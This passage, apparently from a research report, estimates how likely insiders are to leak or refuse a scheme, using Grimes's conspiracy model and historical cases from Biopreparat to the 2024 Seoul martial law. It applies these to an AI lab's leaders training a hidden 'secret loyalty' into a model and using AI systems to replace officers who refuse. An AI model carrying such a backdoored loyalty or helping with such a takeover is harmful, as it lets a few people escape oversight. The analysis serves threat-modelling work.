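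Darby and the Ukraine complainant used official channels and faced no charges, but legal protection did not stop people outside the government from threatening them. Darby had asked investigators to keep his name secret, but learned from television that the defense secretary had thanked him publicly. He never moved back to his home town.

### Why some secrets came out faster

Four features might explain the differences: a single event is easier to recognise than an ongoing programme, proof makes an insider more confident, an approaching harm makes waiting riskier, and a trusted recipient gives the insider someone to tell. The last column below shows how long each person knew of the conduct before telling somebody who could act on it.

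| Insider | Single event | Proof in hand | Harm close | Trusted recipient | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, from 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Did not look for one | 5 years to Fulbright |
| Knight | No | No | No | Not until 1973 | About 3 years |
| Klein | No | Yes | No | Not until 2006 | About 3 years |
| Gun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a friend | Days |
| Darby | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3 weeks |
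| Ukraine complainant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | At most 18 days |

Having proof explains little of the difference in speed. Klein had documents and waited three years, while the Ukraine complainant acted within 18 days on colleagues' accounts. Whether the conduct was a single event predicts speed somewhat better, but Darby reported repeated abuse within weeks. All three insiders who reported quickly faced a harm that was close or continuing in front of them and had someone they trusted to tell. Klein approached the foundation only after the newspaper story had shown that the surveillance existed and that people outside the government cared about it.

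Six famous cases are not enough to separate these causes, particularly because in all the fast ones the harm was close and the insider had a trusted recipient. The cases also leave out insiders who had strong reasons to speak and never did. Ellsberg nearly became one of them. In August 1964 he stayed silent even though he had a single event to disclose, documents in his safe, a vote three days away and at least one senator who would have listened.

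Gun already opposed the war her document concerned, whereas Ellsberg still believed in his and had just got the job he wanted. Engineers at an AI lab who admire their leaders and think the work important may be in Ellsberg's position, however clear the evidence in front of them. Ellsberg estimated that scores of other officials had the same high-level information about Vietnam. The only one known to have contacted Morse that August telephoned him and gave him no papers.

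## Estimating the chance that someone in a large secret will talk

Famous leaks show how long particular secrets lasted. A forecaster estimating how long a new secret is likely to last needs the number of people who know it and the chance that each of them will leak it in a given period.

David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, made the best-known attempt to estimate the rate at which people in a large secret talk, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have involved so many people that one of them would have exposed it by now.

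### Grimes's formula

The model consists of two equations:

L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years. N is the number of people keeping it, and p is each person's chance of letting it out in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them lets it out that year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

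The first equation extends that yearly figure over t years. It assumes that leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, so a secret that has lasted ten years is as likely to leak in its eleventh year as it was in its first. The chance that no leak has happened after t years is exp(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. The first was PRISM, the NSA's program for collecting data from internet companies, which Snowden disclosed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama suffering from syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods, which put innocent people in prison.

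| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 (all NSA staff) | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 (recent officer staff of the Public Health Service) | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 (modern forensic staff) | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, it had reached at least an even chance of doing so. L equals one half when tφ is 0.693, so a secret that lasted six years had a φ of 0.693 ÷ 6, or 11.6 percent a year. He then divided that yearly risk among the staff:

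p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N)

PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years, so φ is the same for both. The FBI's p is 60 times higher only because Grimes divided the risk among 500 people, compared with 30,000 for PRISM. The difference between his highest and lowest values therefore reflects the size of the organisations and isn't evidence that FBI staff were less discreet.

How long one secret took to come out is also weak evidence about the yearly risk of exposure. With a risk of 2 percent a year, about one secret in nine would come out within six years, and with a risk of 40 percent a year, about one in eleven would stay hidden for more than six years.

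### A secret kept for three years

Suppose the leaders of an AI lab need three years to prepare a power grab. The model gives these chances that somebody exposes it in that time:

| Informed people | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 69% |

If 2,000 people know the secret, the leaders can almost ignore the risk of exposure at the lowest value, but they will probably fail at the highest. If only 20 know, exposure is unlikely at either value.

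Grimes used the lowest value of p in his main calculations, to be as generous as possible to believers in conspiracies. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. But at that value, a secret shared by 1,000 people takes 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. He based his conclusion partly on how many people could share a secret while keeping the risk of exposure below 5 percent. At the lowest p, the limit is 1,257 people for ten years, or 125 for a century. At the highest p, it is only about 20 people for ten years.

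*Can You Keep a Secret?*, by Ross, points out that smaller groups are a problem for the argument. For 100 people, Grimes's method gives a 4 percent chance of exposure within a century, and the chance takes about 7,327 years to reach 95 percent. Ross concludes that the model cannot rule out small conspiracies. Even this conclusion depends on which of the three cases one trusts, because the model's highest p would give the same 100 people a 91 percent chance of exposure within a century.

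### A correction, and a remaining flaw

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the paper, fixed an error in the first equation. The original equation was wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed over time. It showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. The corrected equation adds up the risk year by year. This changes the paper's estimate of how many people could hide a single past event, but not the results for a constant number of people, including those above.

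The correction leaves another problem in place. Since φ is a probability, it can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent. That limit applies whether ten thousand people know or ten million. The first equation needs the average number of leaks in a year, which is roughly p × N and can be well above 1, but Grimes gave it the chance of at least one leak. A simpler formula avoids the problem:

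L = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

For 2,000 people over three years at the highest p, this gives 77 percent instead of 69, but for 20 people the difference is negligible.

The flaw also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to claims about the pandemic and measured time in weeks. He calculated that a plot involving the 886,640 employees of 14 drug developers would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With the same people and leak rate but time measured in years, the formula gives just over three years. The discrepancy is noticeable only when p × N is large, so a lab with a few dozen informed people can ignore it.

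### Objections to the three cases

Like the lists of exposed frauds, Grimes's sample leaves out the secrets that stayed hidden. Hagen (2022) makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, drawing on the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a perfectly kept secret, however many there are. Grimes had conceded that his sample might make p too high, but he thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it.

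How much the sample distorts the estimate of p depends on the share of secrets that stay hidden. If two in three do, as with corporate fraud, and they are about as large and as old as the exposed ones, the true p is about a third of Grimes's figure. That threefold change is much smaller than the sixtyfold difference between his own values of p.

The head counts matter more. Grimes counted everyone at the NSA, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM. He did so because a larger head count lowers the estimated chance that any one person will leak, which favours the conspirators. But he also counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 as parties to a faked moon landing, which makes exposure look much more likely. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that many people can work on a conspiracy without knowing its aim. Hagen suggests that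 a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a faked landing.

The two choices would roughly cancel out if the same fraction of staff knew the secret in both organisations, because the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N. A forecaster who counts only the informed group at an AI lab needs a p calculated from informed groups too. If 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew enough about PRISM to describe it, the leak rate among them would be 30 times Grimes's figure, or about 1 in 8,100.

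A more extreme assumption for the FBI case is that only the laboratory's 28 analysts who compared hairs under a microscope knew. A later review found that at least 26 of them had given misleading testimony. Under this assumption, the leak rate was 1 in 230, and a secret shared by 20 people would have a 22 percent chance of coming out within three years, instead of 1.5 percent. But 28 is certainly too few, because Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI chemist who exposed the laboratory, was not one of the hair analysts.

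Dentith also argues that none of the people who revealed these secrets was a conspirator. Snowden and Whitehurst discovered what others were doing, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job with the Public Health Service. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three worked inside the institutions concerned. Even so, a forecaster can use their cases only to estimate how often employees expose a scheme they come across but never agreed to join. Engineers whom a lab's leaders had picked for their loyalty might talk much less often.

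Even in Grimes's own examples, a leak did not always end the secret, though he assumed it would. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Another group, including Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about the study to two national newspapers, with no result. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. So p measures how often somebody succeeds in exposing a secret, which is less often than people try.

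Exposure may also come too late to stop a scheme. Coady points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so they can succeed even if they are exposed later. Hagen gives the example of the propaganda for the Iraq war, which even fairly mainstream sources accepted as a conspiracy only when it was too late to matter. If a power grab takes 18 months to complete, a high chance of exposure within ten years does not mean it will be exposed in time to stop it.

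Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee secret. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors were withholding an effective cure, but the study had deceived its subjects since 1932. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers p only modestly, to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Hagen argues that if thousands of people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can safely dismiss claims of other secrets that size. The case shows that such secrets are possible, but one case is little evidence of how common they are. Tuskegee was also an odd secret, because its doctors published their findings in medical journals.

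### Grimes's answer about compartments

Grimes answered the complaint about head counts in the 2021 paper. He wrote that compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their task requires, cannot protect a scientific fraud. Scientists check one another's results, so outsiders would either find the fraud or have to join it. He also increased the number of conspirators as more researchers published on the pandemic. Adding these researchers to a plot among public health bodies cut the time to an even chance of exposure from 171 weeks to 50. He also tested values of p across a hundredfold range.

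This answer is good for climate data, which thousands of independent scientists can examine, but much weaker for an AI lab, whose unreleased models and training data are closed to outsiders. Grimes accepted in 2016 that in some political conspiracies only the people with adequate knowledge would count towards N. An AI lab power grab would be one of these, at least until the lab sold a compromised model to customers who could test it.

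### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and other biological products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Separate military laboratories employed thousands more.

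Biopreparat used layered cover stories. It told junior employees and outsiders that an institute was doing ordinary civilian research. It could tell people who had to know about the military connection that the work was a defence against enemy germ weapons. Only those with higher clearance officially learned that the aim was to produce weapons. Nobody has a reliable count of this last group, and many scientists without clearance must have guessed the real aim.

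Outsiders had clues, including a 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable.

An insider exposed Biopreparat about 15 years after it was founded. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. He described Biopreparat to British intelligence, which shared what he said with the United States. The two governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, but did not tell the public. Soviet officials denied everything and obstructed the inspectors who visited in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992, the year Alibek moved to the United States and confirmed much of Pasechnik's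 account.

If all 30,000 employees knew the secret, Grimes's lowest p gives an 82 percent chance of exposure within 15 years. If one in ten knew, the same p gives 17 percent. His highest p makes exposure almost certain in both cases. Biopreparat is consistent with the model, since the secret did come out, but it contradicts the common belief that thousands of people cannot keep a secret for a decade. The Soviet state punished disclosure severely and controlled the newspapers, and few scientists could travel abroad as Pasechnik did.

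### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb was larger and much shorter. The Army took it over in the summer of 1942, and by mid-1944 it employed about 125,000 people. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each of them to know only what they needed for their own job. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted dials to keep needles within set limits, without knowing that their machines were separating uranium. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

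Compartments were weaker where the work was hardest. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, held regular meetings where scientists discussed one another's problems, because he thought they would solve them faster that way. Groves disliked this but allowed it. In August 1945 Life magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Its guess is probably too low, since Los Alamos told its scientists what they were building.

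The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public until Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, despite many small leaks. Security officers investigated well over a thousand cases of loose talk, and in 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed an article about a mysterious city of scientists in New Mexico. But the government had asked editors not to write about atomic energy, and most complied.

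The Soviet Union learned the secret much sooner. At least four people at Los Alamos passed it information: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. Fuchs had been spying since 1941, when he worked on the British bomb project, and he described the design of the plutonium bomb before its first test. The physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, inferred that there was a weapons programme, and warned Stalin in 1942.

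Scientists who objected to the project did not go to the press. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and kept his reasons to himself. In July 1945 about 70 scientists, mostly in Chicago, signed a petition asking Truman to limit the bomb's use. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

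For the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 people over three years, Grimes's lowest p gives a 70 percent chance of exposure. With 1,000 people, the lowest p gives 1.2 percent and the highest gives 48 percent. Whether the model did well on the Manhattan Project depends on what counts as exposure, since the American public learned nothing useful and the Soviet government learned a great deal. The project is still valuable evidence because it avoids the bias in Grimes's sample. Its leaders always expected to reveal it once they used the bomb, so it would have become famous whether or not anyone leaked it.

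### Telling a rival state instead of the public

An insider can find it easier to tell a rival state than a newspaper. A state can pay him and offer him a new home, and it has experts who can judge technical evidence. Fuchs and Hall were also ideologically sympathetic to the Soviet Union and could imagine that they were helping to balance American power. They could not have justified giving bomb designs to a newspaper in the same way.

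But the rival may use what it learns without telling anyone. The Soviet government used the information to speed up its own bomb, and it had strong reasons to protect its spies. Britain and the United States tried to stop Biopreparat, but they kept their efforts private for more than two years, probably in part to avoid damaging their relations with Gorbachev.

A foreign intelligence service that learned of an AI lab power grab could warn the threatened government or publish the evidence, but it could also steal the compromised model, blackmail the lab's leaders, or wait, hoping the attempt would weaken its rival. Even if it did send a warning, the threatened government might not believe a hostile state. A forecaster should therefore give a leak to a rival state less weight than one to a legislator or a domestic newspaper, even if the leak to the rival is more likely.

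### A leak rate for people who know

The simplest way to estimate a leak rate is to divide the number of exposures by the number of person-years. This gives slightly higher values than Grimes's method but is easier to apply when a secret leaked several times or never.

| Secret and people counted | Person-years | Exposures | Leak rate per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all NSA staff | 180,000 | 1 | 1 in 180,000 |
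| Biopreparat, all staff | 450,000 | 1 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Biopreparat, if one in ten knew | 45,000 | 1 | 1 in 45,000 |
| FBI forensics, all forensic staff | 3,000 | 1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| FBI forensics, hair analysts only | 168 | 1 | 1 in 168 |
| Manhattan Project, about 1,000 informed, to the Soviet Union | 3,000 | At least 4 | 1 in 750 |
| Manhattan Project, the same people, to the public | 3,000 | 0 | Probably below 1 in 1,000 |

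The last row does not show that the rate was zero. If the true rate were 1 leak per 1,000 person-years, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no leaks in 3,000 person-years.

The rows that count whole workforces are the least useful for an AI lab, because most of the people in them had nothing to reveal. Between 28 and 500 people at the FBI knew the secret, which puts its leak rate between 1 in 168 and 1 in 3,000. The rate for spying at Los Alamos falls in the same range. Biopreparat's rate is much lower, but American engineers can travel, resign and call reporters far more easily than Soviet scientists could.

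A reasonable middle estimate is that each person who understands the whole scheme has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it, but the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. If 20 people at a lab knew for three years, the chance of exposure would be about 6 percent, with a range from 0.6 to 45 percent. If 2,000 people knew for three years, the chance would be about 45 percent even at the lowest of these rates.

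These figures assume that people who know only part of the scheme do not recognise it. A lab has a good cover story, because safety researchers build models with hidden goals to learn how to detect them. An engineer preparing data to train a real secret loyalty into a model could believe she was helping with such an experiment, much as some of Biopreparat's staff could believe they were working on defence. She would join the informed group only if she found out where the model would be deployed.

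## Officers who refused orders they held illegitimate

Someone who refuses an order can delay a scheme that depends on his work without proving anything to anyone, whereas a leaker needs a recipient and usually evidence that the recipient will believe. But he can refuse only when the order arrives, which may be hours before the scheme succeeds or fails, and his refusal achieves little if somebody else will do the work instead.

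Suppose each officer independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing an order. If plotters need five irreplaceable officers to do five different jobs, the chance that all five obey is about 3 percent, so refusals will almost always stop the plot. If the plotters need only one job done and any of five officers could do it, they can ask each in turn. The chance that all five refuse is again about 3 percent, so refusals will almost never stop the plot. Leaders who can use AI systems in place of soldiers effectively have a very long list of substitutes.

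An officer can refuse openly, delay by asking for written confirmation or more time, or pretend to comply by accepting the order and then not passing it on. Open refusal is the most dangerous for him because his superior can punish and replace him at once, but it may encourage other officers who hear of it. If he pretends to comply, his superior has no reason to replace him, but his colleagues see one more officer who seems to be going along with the order, and a court may later see him the same way.

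### The duty to disobey

A soldier's duty to obey his superiors has limits. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders can escape liability only if the law required him to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly" unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. American military law lets a soldier presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. In 1958 an Israeli military court wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag, and convicted border policemen who had acted on orders when they shot villagers on their way home from work.

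The rule that soldiers must refuse only "manifestly" illegal orders protects a soldier who obeys an order that later turns out to be illegal. It gives much less protection to a soldier who refuses an order he suspects is illegal, because he is safe only if a court later agrees with him. He sometimes has only minutes to predict the court's decision, and the plotters may choose the judges if they win.

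An order to torture someone is easy to judge. After South Korean policemen tortured a student to death in 1987, the country's Supreme Court held that subordinates must not follow a superior's illegal order, a ruling a law professor cites in Hankyoreh 21's *Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's Day* (2026). An order to send troops to a parliament is harder to judge, because the troops might be going there to protect it. Plotters also tend to use real legal powers, such as martial law, and to give their orders through an officer's usual superior. An engineer at an AI lab would have similar doubts if the chief executive described a hidden loyalty as a security measure.

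### Berlin in 1920 and Beijing in 1989

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade that the German government had tried to disband marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The government knew trouble was coming, because General Walther von Lüttwitz, who led the coup with Kapp, had put his demands to the president in person three days earlier. But when the defence minister asked the senior generals in Berlin to resist, most of them refused to let their troops fire on other German troops. This first important refusal of the Kapp Putsch helped the plotters, and the ministers fled.

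Kapp now held the ministries, but most of their senior civil servants told him in the first days that they would take instructions only from the legal government. The central bank refused to pay out money without an authorised signature. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of Berlin's power and water. Kapp gave up on 17 March, the fifth day of the coup.

The strike probably did more damage to Kapp's putsch than the officials' refusals did, though nobody can fully separate the two effects. But the officials were hard to replace, because Kapp had few supporters who could run a ministry and he needed nearly all the ministries at once, as in the plot with five jobs. In parts of eastern Germany, where the local commanders backed him, senior officials recognised his government.

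General Xu Qinxian's refusal in Beijing had the opposite result. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best. Historians knew only parts of his story until a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The video dates the trial to 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). In The New York Times's *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), three historians of the Tiananmen protests said they believed the video was authentic.

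On 18 May 1989 Xu's superiors summoned him from a hospital, where he was recovering from a kidney stone, to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. At about 4 p.m. they told him to send 15,000 armed soldiers to impose martial law on the capital, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks. The transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) shows that he asked a few questions about weapons and then refused in the same meeting. He said that the protests called for a political solution, and that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. He told his superiors that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

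Xu then weakened his refusal. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to the 38th Army's political commissar, adding that he could not carry it out himself. He told the court that he thought the army should obey and that only he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution". The day after the call, an officer begged him to stay with the army, and he agreed, but his superiors had already decided to do without him.

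The 38th Army went into Beijing under a new commander and became notorious for shooting protesters and bystanders. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June, 16 days after Xu's refusal. A court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

Xu had reason to play down his disobedience in the military court, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate it. They disagreed on some details, such as whether he had said the order should come from the state and not the Party. But they agreed on when he refused, what he refused to do and that he passed the order on, so these facts are fairly secure.

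Other commanders may also have had doubts, but the way orders were given made it hard for them to find out about each other. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) described top commanders being called to headquarters to pledge their support, but according to the trial, Xu received his orders separately and orally. Wu Renhua, one of the historians who examined the video, thinks this may have been meant to stop commanders from sharing their concerns. News of the refusal did get out, since the prosecutors read aloud foreign press reports and leaflets from the square that called Xu a hero, but neither the refusal nor the news of it stopped the operation.

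### Moscow in 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group led by Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency in the Soviet Union while holding Gorbachev at his holiday home. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the republic's parliament building. Late on the second day, the plotters wanted the Alpha Group, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, to storm the building.

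In a television interview a few days later, which the Los Angeles Times covers in *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin said that KGB leaders called in about 20 Alpha commanders one by one and threatened them with court-martial and execution. He said that all of them refused, and refused again when the leaders gathered them in a gym. The attack was due at 6 p.m. on 20 August, but the plotters put it off to 8 p.m., then 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. By dawn the coup was falling apart.

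Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, says in The Moscow Times (2011) that on the evening of 19 August a deputy defence minister ordered him to arrest Yeltsin, and that he and all his deputies refused. He says he then telephoned Alpha's commander, who also agreed not to make the arrest.

*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from an American defence institute, is more sceptical about Grachev. He had attended planning sessions for the coup on 5 and 16 August, and on 20 August he joined the meeting that planned the attack on the parliament. He later testified that he considered the attack a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself, and another general confirmed that nobody at the meeting refused. Grachev was also negotiating privately with Yeltsin, so he was prepared for either result. By the time the study appeared he was Yeltsin's defence minister,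 which gave him good reason to say he had doubted the plan.

The study concludes that the army did not mutiny. Its commanders sent tanks into Moscow as ordered, but were very reluctant to use them against civilians. On the night of 20 August the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, heard how large the crowds around parliament were and told the troops to halt. The study therefore credits the crowds more than any officer's refusal. Alpha may be an exception, but most of the evidence for its refusal comes from people who were on the winning side when they described it.

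Officers also had a practical reason for caution. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) quotes one who said that since 1988 his orders to use troops against civilians had come only by telephone, and that Gorbachev then acted as if he knew nothing about them. The plotters of 1991 would not put their orders in writing either, so commanders suspected that the army would take the blame for any deaths. Leaders who avoid written orders leave less evidence to leak, but they also give subordinates a reason to refuse.

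### Brazil in 2022

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was due to take office on 1 January 2023. The Supreme Court's 2025 record describes meetings in December 2022 at which Bolsonaro and his defence minister showed the armed forces' commanders drafts of a decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result.

The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, would not support it. Baptista Junior testified that at a meeting on 14 December he asked the minister whether the document meant that the elected president would not take office. When the minister did not answer, Baptista Junior refused to accept the document and left the room. He also testified that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes denied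 making that threat and said he had only warned Bolsonaro of the legal consequences.

Baptista Junior testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his forces to Bolsonaro, which Garnier denied. The navy could not have controlled so large a country without the army, which made Freire Gomes very hard to bypass, so the plotters tried to pressure him instead. Walter Braga Netto, a retired general and Bolsonaro's running mate, called Freire Gomes a coward in a private message and encouraged an ally to attack Baptista Junior and his family. Bolsonaro never signed a decree. In September 2025 the court sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison, and Garnier to 24 years. One of the five judges voted to acquit both men of attempting a coup.

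Neither commander told the police, the courts or the president-elect what Bolsonaro had proposed. They first described the meetings to federal police in early 2024, more than a year later. The plan was still a proposal when they refused it, and they had weeks to warn Lula. By refusing, they kept their own forces out of the plan, but the people behind it stayed free and in contact with one another.

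### Seoul on 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end it by a vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group in the army's Capital Defence Command, was among the officers who received orders that night. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025 for refusing unlawful orders, but in August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection.

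The times below come mainly from Hankyoreh 21, with additions from Segye Ilbo's *"Don't Cross Seogang Bridge" Colonel Cho Goes to Trial* and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Cho Sung-hyun Indicted for Sending Troops to the Assembly*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.48 p.m. | Cho's commander, Lee Jin-woo, tells him to be ready to assemble troops, and later calls it a surprise drill |
| 10.27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
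| 11.10 to 11.17 p.m. | Cho's first troops leave for the Assembly, and he tells others to take batons and follow |
| 12.42 a.m. | Lee orders him to enter the main building and drag out the lawmakers |
| About 12.43 a.m. | Cho, who had said "understood", calls back and asks Lee to reconsider |
| About 1 a.m. | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| 1.04 a.m. | Fifty more of Cho's soldiers reach Seogang Bridge. He allegedly tells their major to remove everyone from the Assembly |
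| About 1.20 a.m. | Cho tells the major that something is wrong, and that he should wait and not go in |

Cho didn't openly refuse. He told Lee that his unit could not do the job alone and suggested talking to the special forces commander. Fifteen of his soldiers had already climbed the Assembly's wall, but he says he never passed them the order to drag out lawmakers. By his own testimony, he did pass on Lee's revised order to clear a path through the crowd when the special forces brought the lawmakers out. Prosecutors also have a recording in which he tells a caller, presumably Lee, that he will continue the operation, though an officer pretending to comply would have said the same thing.

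The first special prosecutor did not charge Cho, because he had quickly undone the illegal situation he had helped create. According to Ha (2026), in *"Don't Cross Seogang Bridge" Cho Sung-hyun Indicted Too*, an official on that prosecutor's team said that prosecuting an officer for not refusing an unlawful order meant judging him with hindsight. The second special prosecutor thinks Cho supported martial law until the Assembly voted it down.

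Cho's trial opened on 12 November 2026, and much of it concerns what he understood when the orders arrived. His lawyers deny that he told the major to remove everyone, and argue that he found it hard to judge which parts of Lee's orders were unlawful. OhmyNews' *The Judge's Question to Cho Sung-hyun* reports that the presiding judge responded by asking Cho why he thought citizens were blocking the Assembly's doors against his troops. At 10 p.m. a colonel could reasonably have believed the operation was a terrorism drill, but that would have been much harder to believe by half past midnight, when soldiers were climbing the wall past protesters.

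Other officers that night also obeyed some orders and resisted others. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag out the lawmakers. One of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak passed this on to him between 12.50 and 1 a.m., just before the vote (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, became known for telling parliament that Yoon had told him to "round them all up". *Hong Jang-won and Cho Sung-hyun Also Joined Insurrection* (Choi, 2026) reports that the second special prosecutor charged Hong too, for telling his staff to set up contacts with the police and the military's counterintelligence command after the declaration.

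The attempt failed within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that both sides have appealed, and that the same court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not proved that the two men understood and shared the operation's purpose.

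The plotters may have tried to prevent refusals by choosing their officers in advance. Financial News (2026) reports an allegation that, between March and September 2024, the counterintelligence command screened generals and denied promotion to those who opposed martial law. If this is true, the officers who hesitated in December had already passed a loyalty screening. The heads of an AI lab could screen staff in a similar way through ordinary hiring and promotion.

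Cho's prosecution may give officers more reason to refuse the first order next time, since they could expect a trial for obeying it. But an officer who has already obeyed it may decide that turning back will not save him from prosecution. Ha also mentions lawyers' concern that officers who helped earlier investigators will now withdraw their testimony for fear of charges.

### Refusing without reporting

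| Case | Who refused | How soon | Whom they warned beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1920 | Senior civil servants and the central bank | In the first days | Nobody known, but the government had Lüttwitz's demands | Kapp gave up on the fifth day |
| Beijing, 1989 | General Xu | In the same meeting | Nobody known | A new commander carried out the operation |
| Moscow, 1991 | Alpha Group commanders | Within hours | Nobody known | The attack never took place |
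| Brazil, 2022 | Army and air force commanders | In meetings over about a week | Nobody | Bolsonaro never signed the decree |
| Seoul, 2024 | Colonel Cho, in part | One minute to object, 38 to halt his reinforcements | Nobody | The Assembly ended martial law |

None of these refusers is known to have exposed the plan before it began. Cho and Xu had no chance to, because Cho learned of martial law when the public did and Xu had no independent court or newspaper to turn to. Others had time to act. Grachev knew of the Soviet plot two weeks ahead. Kwak told lawmakers that he had received his unit's targets on 1 December 2024, two days before Yoon's declaration. Brazil's commanders had at least two weeks between the meetings and Lula's inauguration.

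People talked more freely once a plan had failed. Lee Jin-woo spoke to lawmakers on 6 December 2024, and Kwak did so on 10 December, according to The Korea Times (2024). Lee's aide, Captain Oh Sang-bae, had overheard Yoon tell Lee to drag the lawmakers out. Asia Business Daily's *Capital Defense Command Aide* reports that Oh thought "this is wrong" at the time, but decided to testify only after hearing Yoon's lawyers deny the facts.

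An officer who refuses an order avoids taking part in the crime, and he may believe that the plan will fail without him. Reporting it would mean accusing his superior, perhaps without documents, of something that has not happened yet. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chances of refusal and exposure separately. If five engineers at a lab refuse to work on a secret loyalty but keep quiet about it, outsiders still don't know about the plan, and its leaders know not to ask those engineers again.

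### Following the likely winner

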